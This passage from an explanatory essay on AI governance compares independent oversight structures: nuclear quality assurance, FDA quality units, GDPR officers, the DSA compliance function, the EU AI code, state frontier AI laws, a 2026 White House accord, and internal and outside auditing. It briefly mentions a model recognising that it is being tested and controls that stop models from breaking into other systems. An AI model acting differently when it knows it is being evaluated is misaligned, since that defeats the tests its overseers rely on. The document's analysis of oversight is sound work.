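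Congress ordered a study of what had gone wrong, which the NRC published in 1984 as *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*. The study traced the worst problems to utility managers who had failed to keep control of their projects, and it criticised the NRC for being slow to notice. It also covered projects that had gone well under the same rule, which makes it more informative than an inquiry into a single disaster. Appendix B evidently did not make weak managers competent. It may still have helped better ones, but the rule applied to every plant, so there were no plants without it for comparison.

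The rule may soon become partly optional, because in 2026 the NRC proposed letting licensees choose a newer, internationally aligned quality standard. The proposal was one of 17 changes in a package that Power Magazine links to a presidential order to overhaul nuclear regulation.

Drug companies sometimes ignore their quality units too. FDAnews reproduces an inspection report on a manufacturer whose written procedures omitted the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream and approved its manufacturing and quality control records. Missing or ignored procedures for quality units have for years been one of the most common findings reported by Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors.

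These findings show that the rule produces a lot of paperwork and that companies often get even that wrong. They also show that a clear right of approval is easier to check than a general requirement for independence. The inspector needed only to see who had signed for batch 5994, whereas deciding whether a nuclear inspector has "sufficient" independence means judging how a whole organisation behaves under pressure.

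### Officers who advise but don't decide

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some companies to appoint a data protection officer, including those whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. Under Article 39, the officer advises the company on data protection law, monitors whether it complies, and deals with the regulator. Under Article 38, the company must involve the officer early and provide resources and access to its data processing. It may not tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer must report directly to the highest level of management.

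The data protection officer may have another job, provided it doesn't create a conflict of interests. In X-FAB Dresden (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict can arise if the other job involves deciding the purposes and methods of data processing. For example, a head of marketing who chooses which customer data to collect could not also be the officer who monitors that collection.

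Suppose a social media company wants to read its users' address books to suggest friends. The product team designs the feature, and the officer advises that the company needs clearer consent and should delete the data of people who have no account. The company can reject this advice and launch anyway. If it accepts, the product team writes the code. The officer has no veto but is much better protected than a drug company's quality unit.

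Regulators enforce these protections. In 2022 the Berlin data protection authority fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000 because its data protection officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it. The officer therefore had to monitor their own decisions. In 2023, 25 European authorities surveyed officers and their employers and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the knowledge they needed and weren't told how to do their work, but the authorities also found that some had too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management. Officers and employers answering a regulator are likely to present the employer favorably. The survey also did not measure whether companies with better-protected officers collected less data, so it doesn't resolve the difference between Waldman's account of privacy work and Bamberger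 and Mulligan's.

The Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 41 requires a compliance function that is independent of the company's operations and has enough authority, stature and resources. Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body, and the company can't remove that person without the management body's approval. Bank supervisors recommend very similar protection for chief risk officers.

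The compliance function must ensure that the company identifies serious risks and takes reasonable measures against them. If a video platform's recommendations steer teenagers towards material about self-harm, compliance staff must ensure that engineers change the recommendations, but the Act doesn't give compliance staff the power to order the change. They can warn the management body, which is accountable for the arrangements. An outside auditor also examines the company every year, at the company's expense.

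The European Commission can also punish a company for what its product does. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading account verification, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers. X was legally required to have an independent compliance function, but this had not prevented the breaches. One company's case is weak evidence about whether the requirement works, particularly as X's owner had openly opposed the law. Still, a regulator that can examine the product has less need to rely on the company's formal structure.

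### The EU's code for AI developers

AI companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The chapter requires signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for the most serious risks, and leaves them some choice about how. It then describes an allocation that it presumes to be good enough:

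- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research and product, own it and manage the mitigation.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process is adequate.

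This list adds the board to the three lines model. None of the other AI rules covered here comes closer to requiring a central safety group separate from product teams. An executive in charge of both research and safety, like OpenAI's Mia Glaese since July 2026, could not fill the third role on the list. OpenAI could give that role to somebody else, or argue that a different division of these roles suits it better.

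The code separates executives more clearly than it separates their staff. Safety specialists could work within engineering teams, and the company would still fit the presumption as long as the executive who monitors risk was not responsible for launching products. The Commission's powers to fine general-purpose AI developers under the Act were due to begin only in August 2026, so there is no useful record yet of how strictly it will interpret the code.

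### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance practices for ensuring that it follows its own processes, and how it uses outsiders to assess risks. The law does not specify what those practices should be, so a company could describe a governance system in which the head of each product approves its release.

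A company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest companies covered, whose revenue is just above $500 million. The fine is trivial for the largest companies, so damage to their reputation probably matters more.

SB 53 also protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger, and it must give them an anonymous way to report one internally. These rules apply on any team, so they give a safety specialist embedded in a product team some of the protection that a separate reporting line would. Boeing's experience suggests that staff may still fear for their pay.

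New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements for a published framework, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state requires an outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

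None of the three requires a central safety group. If auditors compare a company only with its own framework, companies with vague frameworks will pass most easily, and a company that has promised its safety group a veto will take on a legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids.

### Does the White House accord require an independent team?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord has four layers. The first is internal controls, which monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether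 the company has fixed any problems. The third is an outside auditor that makes a separate assessment, and the fourth is a board committee that receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord does not require the internal team to be independent of product teams. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, which uses "independent" for the outside auditor and the board committee but never for the team. A company could meet the requirement for a team by appointing five engineers from the group that builds its chatbot, under the manager responsible for launching it. The difference in wording suggests that the drafters left out independence for the team deliberately, though it may simply be a careless omission in a two-page document.

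The accord came without dates. The companies agreed some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

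Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have promised to hire them by New Year's Eve, and they could keep that promise by signing a contract before any audit is done.

The team's job also seems to have changed. In the accord, it checks whether the monitoring works. In the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". If the same people run the monitoring and check it, they are assessing their own work. The difference in wording may be loose drafting by a press office, but a company that wanted to do the minimum could choose whichever version suited it.

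Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements for the US government, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord is not binding. The companies "believe" that each "should" adopt the four layers, and no government lawyer would accept either word in an enforceable agreement. Martin adds that the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives. He is right about enforcement but slightly too harsh about the wording, since the accord ends by stating that the companies are committed to the measures whether or not the law requires them.

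*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police each other. They would probably need access to one another's test results to do so. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord allows that its measures may later become law, and Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Until then, the dates mainly give journalists and the companies' own safety staff something specific to ask about.

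### Internal auditors

A central safety group checks the product teams, but it can also make mistakes or tell the board what executives want the board to hear. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a separate team to check the safety group's work, which would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. The head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks.

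Suppose the safety group reports that a new model refused 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks. An internal auditor would ask who chose the requests, whether the group left out any kinds of attack, and whether the model's developers had run the tests themselves. They might also compare the group's earlier predictions with what models did once customers had them. An auditor with the right skills could also look for signs that the model had recognised that it was being tested.

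Schuett also wants internal auditors to check whether a company follows its safety framework. If the framework requires a pause when safeguards are inadequate, everybody involved has a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. The final report won't show whether this influenced their conclusion, so auditors would need to attend meetings and interview staff. They could also be a contact for whistleblowers, who may trust them more than someone who answers to the chief executive.

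OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and some directors reportedly felt he had withheld information from them. Schuett uses this to show how much can depend on what a board knows, but acknowledges that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

Studies of ordinary companies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are only associations, and fraud is much easier to define than a dangerous capability. Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on having people who can recognise bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest to fix, because someone who can tell whether a test of an AI model is good could probably get a better-paid and more prestigious job designing such tests.

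More checking can also make a board worse informed. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", in which a board receives so many uncoordinated reports from compliance staff, auditors and others that it loses track of what nobody has covered.

### Outside auditors

Internal auditors still work for the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders with secure access to confidential information should verify frontier developers' safety and security claims. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to run OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The outside auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can't show whether executives listen to the people who ran it.

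The proposal grades audits on four levels. At the first, which is about the best AI companies have had so far, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level. The White House accord sets no level, so the audits that companies commission under it could provide very different amounts of assurance. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether even Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

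Auditors whom the company pays have a conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from an AI company and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest but harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing the contract, writing it costs the auditor an expected $3 million. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit body to audit the auditors using government-approved standards. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might be hired as auditors, which is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

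There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

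So a legal duty to hire an auditor achieved little until someone other than the audited company chose, paid and checked the auditors. The Illinois law and the White House accord would need similar arrangements to get the same benefit. The comparison has limits, because anyone with the right equipment can repeat a measurement of chimney smoke, while an AI company's auditor may not know what to measure.

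AI audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so they want each finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. An annual audit of the invented company, which makes about 1,500 releases a year, would mostly describe products that had since changed.

Such an audit would be good at finding missing signatures. If product teams had skipped the required approval for 5 per cent of releases, an auditor who examined 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the audit would not detect a reviewer who had signed all 60 without reading them. The auditor would learn more by repeating the safety tests in full for five releases.
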